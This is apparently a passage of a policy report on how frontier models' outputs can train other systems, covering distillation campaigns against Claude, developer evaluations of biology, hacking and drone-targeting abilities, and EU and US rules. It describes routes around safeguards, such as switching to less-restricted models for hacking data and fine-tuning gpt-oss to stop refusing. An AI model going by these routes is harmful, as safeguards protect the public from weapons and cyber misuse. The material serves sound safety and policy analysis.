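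Zhipu first tried to use Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, for this purpose. Anthropic says Fable's safeguards against hacking requests made the results worse, so Zhipu switched to models that its employees thought had weaker safeguards. Restricting a model's answers can apparently make it less useful for producing training data, but the restrictions offer limited protection if a similarly capable model is less restricted.

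### Replies and outside confirmation

The White House made its own accusation in July, before Anthropic's September report. It alleged that Moonshot had improperly used Fable to create its new model, Kimi K3 (Semafor, *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, 2026). In Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026), researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, and some drew attention to K3's technical innovations.

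China's commerce ministry also denied the charge, in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. One of its arguments was that Chinese models come out so soon after the leading American ones that there would be little time for copying. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that a whole model came from distillation, but it doesn't rule out some use of a new model's answers late in training. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

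The closest thing to outside confirmation is a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published two days before Anthropic's September report. It names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and list Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models the companies copied.

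For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the advisory lists the source models and the skills the companies wanted, but gives no evidence for these findings. The agencies state that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train its R1 and V3 models. Those two source models came out well after DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, so they can't have contributed to the original R1. The agencies may have meant later updates.

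The advisory and Anthropic's report also don't fully match. The agencies state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable to train Kimi K3, while Anthropic says Moonshot's requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, a different line of Claude models. Moonshot could have used both, but Anthropic's account doesn't confirm the claim about Fable. The agencies may also have relied partly on information from the AI companies, so it is unclear how independent their findings are.

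China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory, calling its accusations groundless and distillation a common and neutral technique that US companies also use, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The named companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment about the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). After Anthropic's report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours, according to 林.

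The ministry is right that American companies train on other models' output. Fortune (2026) reported that the US company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, has acknowledged that Anthropic uses distillation to improve its own models. Anthropic objects to covert copying without permission. Permission matters in law and business, but it doesn't affect how much ability a student model gains from a given set of answers.

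### What a model's provider can and cannot see

A provider can count the requests it receives and try to work out who sent them, but it usually can't observe the training that follows. Only the company that holds the student model and its training data can easily compare training with and without Claude's answers. Anthropic reports that its own distillation research produced significant gains in reasoning and coding with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. This makes large gains plausible but doesn't show how much Qwen or Kimi improved.

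Anthropic had an unusually complete view of the MiniMax campaign because it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic compared the timing of the requests with MiniMax's public product plans, and the two matched. This supports the claim that the answers were for training, but it doesn't show how much they improved the finished model.

Large campaigns are also much easier to notice than small ones. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar requests that concentrate on a few abilities. Cyber-Zero needed only 9,464 simulated attempts to improve its models, while Alibaba's total number of exchanges was about 16,000 times larger. In the robot experiment DemoFoundry, a single program from a language model could produce as many simulated demonstrations as the researchers wanted. Someone training a narrow system might therefore send too few requests to stand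 out from ordinary use, and someone running an open-weight generator would send its developer none.

What a provider learns also depends on what its model is for. The drone group used Claude to write code directly into its project files, which presumably helped Anthropic find out about the classifier and its training pictures. A company that sells an image generator might see only requests for pictures of trucks in different weather. Anthropic would be unlikely to see those requests, because Claude doesn't produce realistic photographs.

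Finally, Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, so they can't show how common any kind of misuse is. Distillation by competitors also directly threatens Anthropic's business, which gives it a strong reason to look for such campaigns. It has less commercial reason to look for a small group training one image classifier, and such a group would be harder to find.

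## What developers' published evaluations test

The safety tests that Anthropic and OpenAI describe publicly mostly score what a model writes or does, or what people achieve with its help. OpenAI's 2025 study of the open-weight model gpt-oss came closest to testing whether training on one model's output can give another model dangerous abilities. The researchers trained gpt-oss partly on output from stronger models and then measured its dangerous abilities, but they did this to assess gpt-oss, not the models that supplied the data.

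### Thresholds that depend on the outcome

The large developers set their own thresholds in safety frameworks. Version 3.1 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework bases its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, on "the main foreseeable paths through which a model could result in severe harm." This could include a harmful system trained on a model's output, if the people who analyze the threats think of it.

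OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. This threshold concerns the outcome, which is the help novices receive. If a novice got that help from a small model trained on a larger one's answers, the larger model would still have contributed to it.

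Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, the company explains its judgments in Risk Reports, and outsiders review some of these reports. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has also been able to request such a review. A reviewer could ask whether Anthropic has considered the training route.

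All these definitions start from a harmful result, and evaluators choose which routes to that result they test. Whether a company measures the abilities its model's outputs can pass on to other models therefore depends mainly on which tests the evaluators choose.

### What the model reports measure

Anthropic publishes a long safety report, called a system card, with each major Claude model. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic had biology experts probe the model, ran two uplift trials and added automated tests for both thresholds.

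The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, describes a newer exercise, whose results the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. (Fable 5.2 is the same model with stricter safeguards.) One group of 16 people worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and another group of 16 worked on a scenario about rare earths. Thirteen people in the first group and 14 in the second said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

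The estimates of time saved are a weak measure of uplift because they depend on what participants and graders believe would have happened without the model.

Even a controlled trial, which avoids that problem, may not measure the harmful outcome. CSIS describes one in which people without relevant expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol when they used a leading model rather than only the internet. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, that would mean a success rate of about 54% in the other group. A separate trial of models from mid-2025 had 153 participants do the laboratory work itself and found no significant effect on whether they completed several stages. A written protocol is an intermediate product, like a generated clip of a robot arm, and a good one doesn't guarantee the final result.

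Anthropic's CB-2 assessment relies heavily on the quality of the model's judgment. In an outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found that most of the case rested on the model's failure to give strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice in tests run by people. Those failings are reassuring if the danger is that a chatbot replaces a rare expert. They are less reassuring about a narrow system trained on the model's output, which might perform one step well without any judgment.

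Other tests have the model act as an agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes one in which a version with reduced safety training planned and ran a simulated covert influence campaign. That version did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also ran a set of hacking evaluations, on which Opus 5.5 matched or beat both models. In the parts of the card's summary on weapons, AI research and hacking, Anthropic mentions no test of a second system trained on Claude's answers.

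A summary leaves out most individual tests, so the absence of such tests from this one is only weak evidence that the company ran none. Anthropic has plainly considered whether distillation can pass on dangerous abilities, since its September misuse report refers to the company's own research on such abilities in distilled models. But that report gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the research affected any decision to release a model.

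OpenAI also judges hacking ability by what a model can do itself. In September 2026, it rated GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above High. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, Astra can discover new security flaws in many kinds of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them largely on its own, given suitable tools and access. Given that test result, evidence about what Astra could teach another model would hardly change the rating. That evidence could still affect which safeguards make sense, because restrictions on Astra's own actions don't apply to a model trained on text that Astra has already written.

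For language models, tests of direct answers also give some evidence about transfer to a student model, but they can't establish how much the student would learn. Yang and colleagues found teacher models whose mathematics scores differed by 20 points but whose students scored almost the same.

### Anthropic's drone evaluations

The misuse evaluations most relevant to robots and cameras appear in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published on September 10 alongside the company's misuse report.

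Some of these evaluations concern surveillance and score models' direct answers. In one, models estimated where 6,000 photographs were taken. Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometers. The best human players of a similar game had a median error of 151 kilometers, although they worked from street scenes they could look around in. Another evaluation asked models to identify which social media accounts belonged to the same person. A language model had written the posts, so the generated data was used for testing, not training. Anthropic warns that the posts sound artificial, and uses the scores to compare models, not to measure how well they would do on real accounts.

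In the drone evaluations, a model wrote flight software for a simulated drone, tested it, studied the results and revised it. In the main test, the drone had to hit a vehicle. Each model had five programming sessions at each of nine difficulty levels, with 12 launches per session, for a total of 540 launches. In a second test, the drone dropped payloads, and a flight counted as accurate if its median miss was within five meters.

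| Model | Hits on a parked, easily visible vehicle | Hits over all nine settings | Accurate drops, still target | Accurate drops, weaving target in gusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 20% | nearly all | 28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 13% | 92% | 4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 10% | nearly all | 7% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15% | 1.6% | 83% | almost none |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0.7% | 92% | almost none |

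Opus 5 hit the vehicle in 20% of launches overall, but in 80% on the easiest setting and about 12% across the other eight. The easiest setting accounted for 48 of its roughly 108 hits. When the vehicle's color blended into the background, Opus 5 hit it in 8% of launches and no other model hit it at all. None of the models could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evasive or surrounded by decoys.

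The 540 launches also amount to fewer than 540 independent tests, because they come from 45 programming sessions and launches within a session share most of their software. The hit rate includes early failures, so a model that missed with its first six launches and hit with its last six would score 50%, even if its final program worked every time.

In a third test, the drone had to reach a destination while its satellite navigation failed or gave false readings. With accurate readings, every model except Sonnet 5 could reach the destination. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 got within five meters on about a third of its flights. No model succeeded on the hardest setting.

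All these scores measure how well a language model writes flight software. In the vehicle test, every model wrote its own rules for picking the vehicle out of the camera image, rather than training a network or using existing tracking software. The models could choose their approach but had only basic programming tools and no internet access, so this doesn't show that they couldn't train a detector with better resources.

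This omission probably matters most on the hard settings, where the software kept losing sight of the vehicle. Some real drones have a separate tracking component, and Anthropic writes that adding one would remove the main failure on those settings. The low scores are therefore partly due to the lack of a component that a drone builder might get elsewhere. The Russian group in the misuse report, for instance, had trained its own image classifier on combat footage. A test of flight software can't measure how well such a classifier works, whether it was trained on battlefield images or generated ones.

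Anthropic states that it does not measure uplift directly. It considers its results a floor, because a motivated person would have the internet, real test flights and their own expertise. Treating them as a floor is fair for what the models can contribute to the programming. It is less certain for real drones, because the simulated camera images were much simpler than real ones, which made parts of the task easier, although low-contrast vehicles may have been harder to see than in reality. Materials and manufacturing are also obstacles that simulation scores do not reflect.

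### Project Pilot

In Project Pilot, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs included a real drone that had to find a particular person in an office and follow them. This ability could help a rescue team or someone who wants to spy on people.

Andon Labs divided the task into five parts: mapping the office from video, locating the drone on the map, flying between rooms, detecting the person and following them. Its staff wrote baseline software for each part with the help of coding agents. They then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on simulated versions of the five parts.

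Claude Fable 5 did best. In ten simulated runs, it reached the baseline at least once on every part except mapping, where its best result was about 47% of the baseline. One success in ten runs is a lenient standard, because a model that succeeds in 20% of independent runs has an 89% chance of meeting it (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Fable 5's average performance reached the baseline on three of the five parts.

On the real drone, Fable 5's software followed the person more closely than the baseline software did, but it couldn't navigate from room to room because errors in its map caused errors in its position estimate and route. In one flight, the drone headed for a wall that the software had misidentified as a doorway.

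Project Pilot includes a perception system, because each model had to build a detector from a reference photo of the person's face. Known methods exist for every part of the task, and Anthropic describes the challenge as finding them, adapting them and making them work together. A detector assembled this way gets much of its ability from the original method or network. The detection score therefore reflects how well a model uses existing tools, not how well a detector would work after training on the model's output.

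The experiment took place in one office with few people and a slow drone, so it is limited evidence about surveillance outdoors or in a crowd. It also predates the newest models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports substantial further progress on robotics evaluations.

### Retraining gpt-oss to find its worst case

A developer that tests only the released version of an open-weight model may miss what others can turn it into. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find this out in advance by retraining gpt-oss in August 2025 to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an adversary who was expert in training models, could collect specialist data, and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

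The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which cut its refusals to nearly zero and had little effect on its general abilities. They then trained it further in each field, mostly by reinforcement learning, and compared it with OpenAI's o3, a stronger model that the public could use but not download. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level in both fields.

In biology, retraining gpt-oss raised many of its scores substantially, partly because it now answered questions that it had previously refused. On OpenAI's own tests, the retrained model did one point better than o3 on one measure and worse on the others. In separate tests with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the two performed about equally on average. Retrained gpt-oss was generally the best of the open-weight models, but Wallace and colleagues had not retrained the others, so the comparison probably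 exaggerates its lead. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from models that people could already download, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

Retraining made little difference to hacking performance. The score on professional-level competition exercises rose by less than the margin of error. In more realistic simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any task without hints.

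Some of the training data came from stronger models. In biology, o3 helped produce one of several datasets. The retrained model still performed worse than experts at the skill that dataset targeted. The study doesn't isolate o3's contribution, because the training also included material from other sources, practice with web searches, and the removal of refusals.

The result from the hacking study is clearer. In a side experiment, the researchers trained gpt-oss on successful exercise solutions from an early version of o3. The training did not improve its performance, even after gpt-oss had reworded the solutions in its own style to make them easier to learn from.

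That result seems to conflict with Cyber-Zero, in which training on another model's simulated attempts raised the largest student's score from 22% to 33%. The most likely explanation is that the students started with different abilities. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, and most of its remaining failures were general, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Examples of solved exercises may do little to correct these. The teachers and training sets also differed, so the two experiments don't show how much any particular model could pass on.

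The gpt-oss result is also a poor guide to newer generators. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below the High level in cybersecurity. Thirteen months later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical. A student might learn more from Astra's solutions than gpt-oss learned from those of an early o3, but an experiment with that older model can't show how much more.

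Still, the study shows that a developer can carry out every step of the test: generate data with one model, train a second model on it and measure the second model's dangerous abilities. Kaunismaa and colleagues did much the same when they measured what an open-weight model could learn from a safeguarded model's permitted answers. A test meant to judge the generator would also need a matching model trained without the generator's data.

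The table below sorts the main tests by what the evaluators scored.

| Test | What the evaluators scored | Kind of test | Second system trained on a generator's output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology exercise, Mythos 5.2 | Reports that people wrote with the model | Human uplift, by estimate | No |
| Influence campaign, Opus 5.5 | A simulated campaign | Agent task | No |
| Locating photographs | Distance from the true place | Direct answer | No |
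| Drone software | Simulated hits, drops and navigation | Agent task | No |
| Project Pilot | Five parts of finding and following a person | Agent task | No |
| Retrained gpt-oss, biology | Answers to expert questions | Direct answer | Yes, partly on data made with o3 |
| Retrained gpt-oss, hacking | Competition exercises | Agent task | Yes, in a side experiment |

### Tests in which a model trains other models

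Developers also test whether their models can do AI research, which often involves training smaller systems. In one project, Anthropic had Claude train models on its own to reduce ten kinds of undesirable behavior. Claude found ways to improve the scores for all ten without making the models less capable. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, with only high-level direction from people, trained a model that was 100 times smaller and performed better than one recently published in *Science*.

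In such projects, the larger model can choose the training method, write the code and decide what to try next, while the data comes from experiments or public collections. This engineering work isn't capability transfer, although a project can involve both if the larger model also writes some of the training data.

Developers classify research ability as a question of autonomy because they worry that models could speed up AI development so much that people can't keep it safe, or act against their developer's wishes while doing research inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore has one threshold for automating AI research and another for new biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI likewise tracks self-improvement separately from biology and cybersecurity.

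In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic considered whether the model could replace its research staff and whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It answered no to both. For Mythos 5.2, it again decided the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz disagreed, citing the evaluator METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3 times. On November 10, 2026, a day after the model's release, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

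If an AI agent trains the cup-sorting arm in two days and an engineer would have needed four, someone evaluating autonomy records that the work went twice as fast. Someone evaluating misuse would need to know what the finished arm can do, who could now build one, and how well those people could have done with a free simulator. Scores for research ability don't measure any of this directly, but they are relevant to one obstacle to the training route, which is the engineering. If a model can handle that, a person with little experience may be able to train a narrow system that they couldn't have trained alone.

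### Video and world models

Tests built for language models are hard to apply to a video model, which doesn't write flight software, use a computer or answer a novice's questions.

Training other systems is an openly advertised use of some video and world models. Waymo presents its Genie 3 simulator as a way to prepare its cars for rare events, and the purpose of NVIDIA's DreamGen project was to train robots. Because this use is part of the product, evaluators would not have to imagine an obscure form of misuse to consider it.

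Researchers have also built tests of how useful such training data is. WorldArena and DreamGen Bench both trained simulated robots on generated data, but only to compare generators for ordinary robot tasks. A dangerous-capability evaluation would also need a harmful outcome, a threshold for it and a comparison with the best simulator people could use instead.

The WorldArena results showed that ratings of video quality are a poor guide to what a robot can learn from a video model's output. A developer that wants to know this has to train a robot on that output, at least in simulation.

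## What laws and official guidance count

The European Union counts some of the computing power used to generate training data, but it doesn't try to measure what a system learned from that data. American rules mostly concern large general-purpose models or the unauthorized copying of them. A developer could probably comply with every rule described below without training a second system on its model's output and testing the result.

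### Europe's count of computing power

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts extra duties on companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models. They have to evaluate those models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The law presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The European Commission can also add other models to the group.

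Recital 111 of the EU AI Act lists "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" as examples of what counts toward a model's total training compute. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that trains a model on synthetic data that isn't public should count all the operations used to generate that data, including the operations for data it discarded. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it should count the operations used to generate all 100.

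Under the guidelines, operations used to generate publicly accessible data don't count, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public material. The operations used to train the teacher model in distillation don't count either. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Suppose a company trains a language model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The Commission's approximation for training is

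C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

which gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Some of those tokens came from a private generator with 500 billion parameters, which wrote 2 trillion tokens. The company kept a quarter of them. Writing a token takes roughly a third as many operations per parameter as training on one, so the multiplier is 2 instead of 6, and the generation took 2 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

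| What the company counts | Total operations | Over 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Training and the text it kept | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Training and all the generated text | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The discarded text puts the model over the threshold, although the model never trained on it. If the company had instead downloaded the same half-trillion tokens from a public dataset, its total would be 9.0 × 10²⁴, and the model would be just as capable. The Commission also accepts estimates off by up to 30%, so the true total behind a reported 1.1 × 10²⁵ could be from 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.43 × 10²⁵.

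Training the generator might have taken far more operations than any of this. If it was trained on 20 trillion tokens, it would have needed 6 × 10²⁵ operations, none of which the student's developer has to count. But the main reason to use the generator as a teacher is what it learned in that training, so the number of operations the developer counts is a poor guide to how much the student gained from its teacher.

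A small detector would be far below the threshold. Suppose an image generator makes a million pictures of vehicles at 10¹⁵ operations each, and the developer keeps 100,000 of them. Generating the million pictures takes 10²¹ operations. Training the detector on the 100,000 pictures, 100 times over at 3 × 10¹¹ operations per picture, adds 3 × 10¹⁸. The total is about one ten-thousandth of the threshold, and almost all of it comes from generating the data.

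Generating even the largest robot dataset described earlier took far less computation than the threshold. DreamGen's 240,000 clips took 54 hours to generate on 1,500 GPUs. If each GPU ran at the speed and utilization the Commission assumes in one of its examples (300 trillion operations per second at 50% utilization), that was about 4.4 × 10²² operations, less than half a percent of the threshold.

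A detector or a robot controller would also be outside these rules because it isn't a general-purpose model. The Commission's example is a model trained only to play chess or video games, which is out of scope even if its training used 10²⁴ operations.

An image generator may well be in scope. As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. One image model with a billion parameters, which the Commission uses as a reference, took about 10²³ operations, a hundredth of what triggers the extra duties. The maker of such a model might have to document it and publish a summary of its training data, without having to assess whether anyone could use its images to train a weapon's vision system.

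If every provider complied, the Commission would learn roughly how many operations went into each large model, including those used for private data generation. The summary of training data might also show that a model had trained on another model's output. The Commission wouldn't learn how the model would have performed without that output. It also wouldn't know how many of the operations were used to generate data, unless the provider reported them separately.

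The total is also difficult to check. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research center, discusses the challenge of verifying both declared and undeclared training runs. Data generation may be even harder to verify, because it uses a model the same way any other large batch of requests does.

### Risk assessment under the Code of Practice

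Counting operations only determines who has the extra duties. Companies can follow the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which explains what those duties involve. Signing the code is voluntary but is one way to show compliance with the Act.

The chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories develop scenarios for each harm, test the model and report their findings to the Commission's AI Office. Their tests can include question sets, simulations, adversarial testing and studies of human uplift.

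This gives a signatory room to consider training data. One developer's cyberattack scenarios might include someone training a small open model on a large model's solutions to hacking exercises. Another developer might consider only attacks that use the large model directly. Like the company frameworks, the Code starts from the harm, and what gets evaluated depends largely on which routes to that harm the evaluators think of.

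Surveillance cameras and the vision systems of conventional weapons are not among the four named risks, so the Code would require a provider to assess them only if the provider had identified them as a further risk. Makers of image and video generators are the most likely to need such an assessment, but many of their models may not be subject to the extra duties.

If all developers complied fully, the AI Office would learn about capability transfer from those that had chosen to test for it. It could also ask the others, because the Act has allowed the Commission since August 2026 to request information from providers and to evaluate general-purpose models itself.

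### American guidance on misuse

The most detailed American guidance on this subject is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second public draft also known as AI 800-1. The institute was part of NIST, the US standards agency. The guidelines are voluntary and mainly address the first developer of a large general-purpose model. A footnote excludes risks from other kinds of model but acknowledges that "many smaller, domain-specific models can also be misused in harmful ways."

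The guidance therefore covers a large generator but not a detector trained on its pictures. It may not cover every generator, because the definition it uses requires "at least tens of billions of parameters," and some image models are smaller.

Before training a model, developers should write threat profiles. Each profile identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, and how the model could help with each task. For the cup-sorting arm, the chain would be to collect training data, train a controller, build or buy the arm, and use it. A video model can help with the first task but can't do any of the others. A developer that wrote out the whole chain would have a good chance of noticing this.

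The draft also sensibly recommends that developers account for tools that are already available and estimate only the risk that the new model adds. Generated pictures of military vehicles, for example, added little for a developer who already had simulator renderings. A risk assessment that followed the guidance would therefore have to specify which tools the person misusing the model already had.

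The advice on testing fits the training route less well. Under this advice, developers should evaluate a model during training, after training, and "when integrated into a downstream system or interface." The last case covers a product that runs the model. The arm's controller doesn't run the video model, so a developer could follow the advice fully and never test the controller.

Another recommendation is that developers protect their models against extraction attacks, in which someone uses a model's answers to reconstruct all or part of it. This is meant to prevent unauthorized access and copying. But someone who generates pictures of trucks to train a detector isn't copying the model, and may be an ordinary paying customer.

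A developer that follows the draft keeps records of its evaluation tasks, its results and enough of its method for others to repeat the work. If it had tested a trained system, those records could show clearly how much ability transferred. But the guidelines are voluntary, and a developer may share sensitive details only with national security agencies or not at all.

NIST has since been working on more specific advice. Its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) covers language models and agents, so it is of limited use for testing a video generator. On November 24, 2026, NIST opened another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, for comment until February 22. "SI" stands for "super intelligence," the term US agencies now use for advanced AI. Guidance on uplift would be a suitable place to explain how to test a trained system against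 the best alternative.

Guidance on reporting incidents is unlikely to cover training data that someone asks a generator to produce. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is about incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, whereas a generator that produces training data on request is following instructions.

### California and New York

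California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. This list doesn't include data generation, so the European and Californian totals for the same model could differ. The language model in the example above would be well below California's threshold whether or not data generation is counted.

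Developers of models above the threshold have to publish safety information. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists a framework for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and public transparency reports. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by the scale of the harm, such as dozens of deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also lists what a model might do: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention, or evade control. A company could reasonably treat text that trains a smaller model in weapons work as expert-level help. Pictures that train a drone's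 vision system are much harder to fit into any of these categories, even if the drone later kills people.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) finds that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. However, this finding concerns general-purpose models and creates no duties.

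A separate California law requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post documentation about the data they trained on, according to the digest of SB 53 published by CalMatters. This would apply to a small chatbot trained on a larger model's answers, but not to a detector or robot controller, because neither is generative. If developers fully complied with both laws, the state would have some information about where chatbots get their training data, and whatever the largest developers chose to publish about their tests.

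New York came closer to regulating capability transfer directly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. The version she signed covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, as well as models made from them by "knowledge distillation" if the computing cost more than $5 million. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a smaller model counted as distilled if it had learned from a larger model or its output, and the two had "similar capabilities."

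This clause would have regulated a student model because of where its training data came from, but it suited companies that distill large commercial models better than people building narrow systems. A robot controller wouldn't have counted as distilled, because its capabilities aren't similar to those of a video model. Most of the small language models in published experiments would also have been exempt, because fine-tuning one on a few thousand examples costs far less than $5 million.

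The RAISE Act's coverage of distilled models seems not to have survived. Hochul signed an amended version on March 27, 2026. It closely tracks the Californian law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that it uses California's definition of which models are covered. The National Law Review had reported that distilled models would remain covered, but that was before the amendment passed.

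New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can count as large developers under the law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. A small group that trains a dangerous system would not be in that category, whatever data it used.

New York will also collect incident reports, which could in principle reveal harm done by a system someone else built from a covered model. But Hochul's approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows that a developer may know little about an incident when an unaffiliated third party has modified its model. The developer would usually know even less about a separate system that had only trained on its model's output. Without the distillation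 clause, New York would learn roughly as much as California does.

### Federal action against copying

The federal government responded in 2026 to the distillation campaigns that American companies had reported. On April 22, a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require assessments of attacks that extract a model's abilities, create a public list of those responsible and authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). It targets "improper query-and-copy techniques," as quoted in The Next Web (2026).

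A day later, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum on the same subject. It directs federal agencies to share intelligence with American developers, help them strengthen their defenses and look for ways to hold foreign companies accountable. The Next Web describes it as a nonbinding statement of policy.

The memorandum's author, Michael Kratsios, also said that the copies don't replicate the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). That is consistent with most of the distillation experiments, in which students closed only part of the gap. It is only mildly reassuring about misuse, because a student that falls well short of its teacher overall may still be good enough at one dangerous task.

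In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accepted distillation as a legitimate technique but objected to its unauthorized use on an industrial scale. They recommended that American developers detect suspicious accounts, share their findings with one another, and "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. Altering responses is meant to reduce capability transfer itself by making them less useful as training data. Measuring how well this works requires training one student model on the altered responses and another on the originals. Customers wrongly suspected of distillation could also get worse answers.

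Such mistakes are likely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press (2026) that separating unauthorized distillation from legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack."

All of this depends on who takes the data and whether they have permission. If every company cooperated, the government would learn a lot about who was sending requests, how many they sent and which skills they wanted, but little about what the resulting models could do. It would learn nothing about customers who stayed within the terms of use or people who ran a downloaded generator on their own computers.

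### Export controls

China's list of export-controlled technologies has included some AI technologies since 2020. Such controls could easily miss generated training data, depending on whether they cover only the model or also its use from abroad.

Suppose a country required a license to install a video model on a foreign customer's computers, but not to let the customer use it through a programming interface. The customer could still download a hundred thousand clips without any license and train a robot on them. The robot could learn the same things as it would from clips made on an installed copy. The government would have a record of every licensed installation, but it wouldn't find out about the clips or the robot through these rules.

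## Arguments over whether the generator should be tested for what it can train

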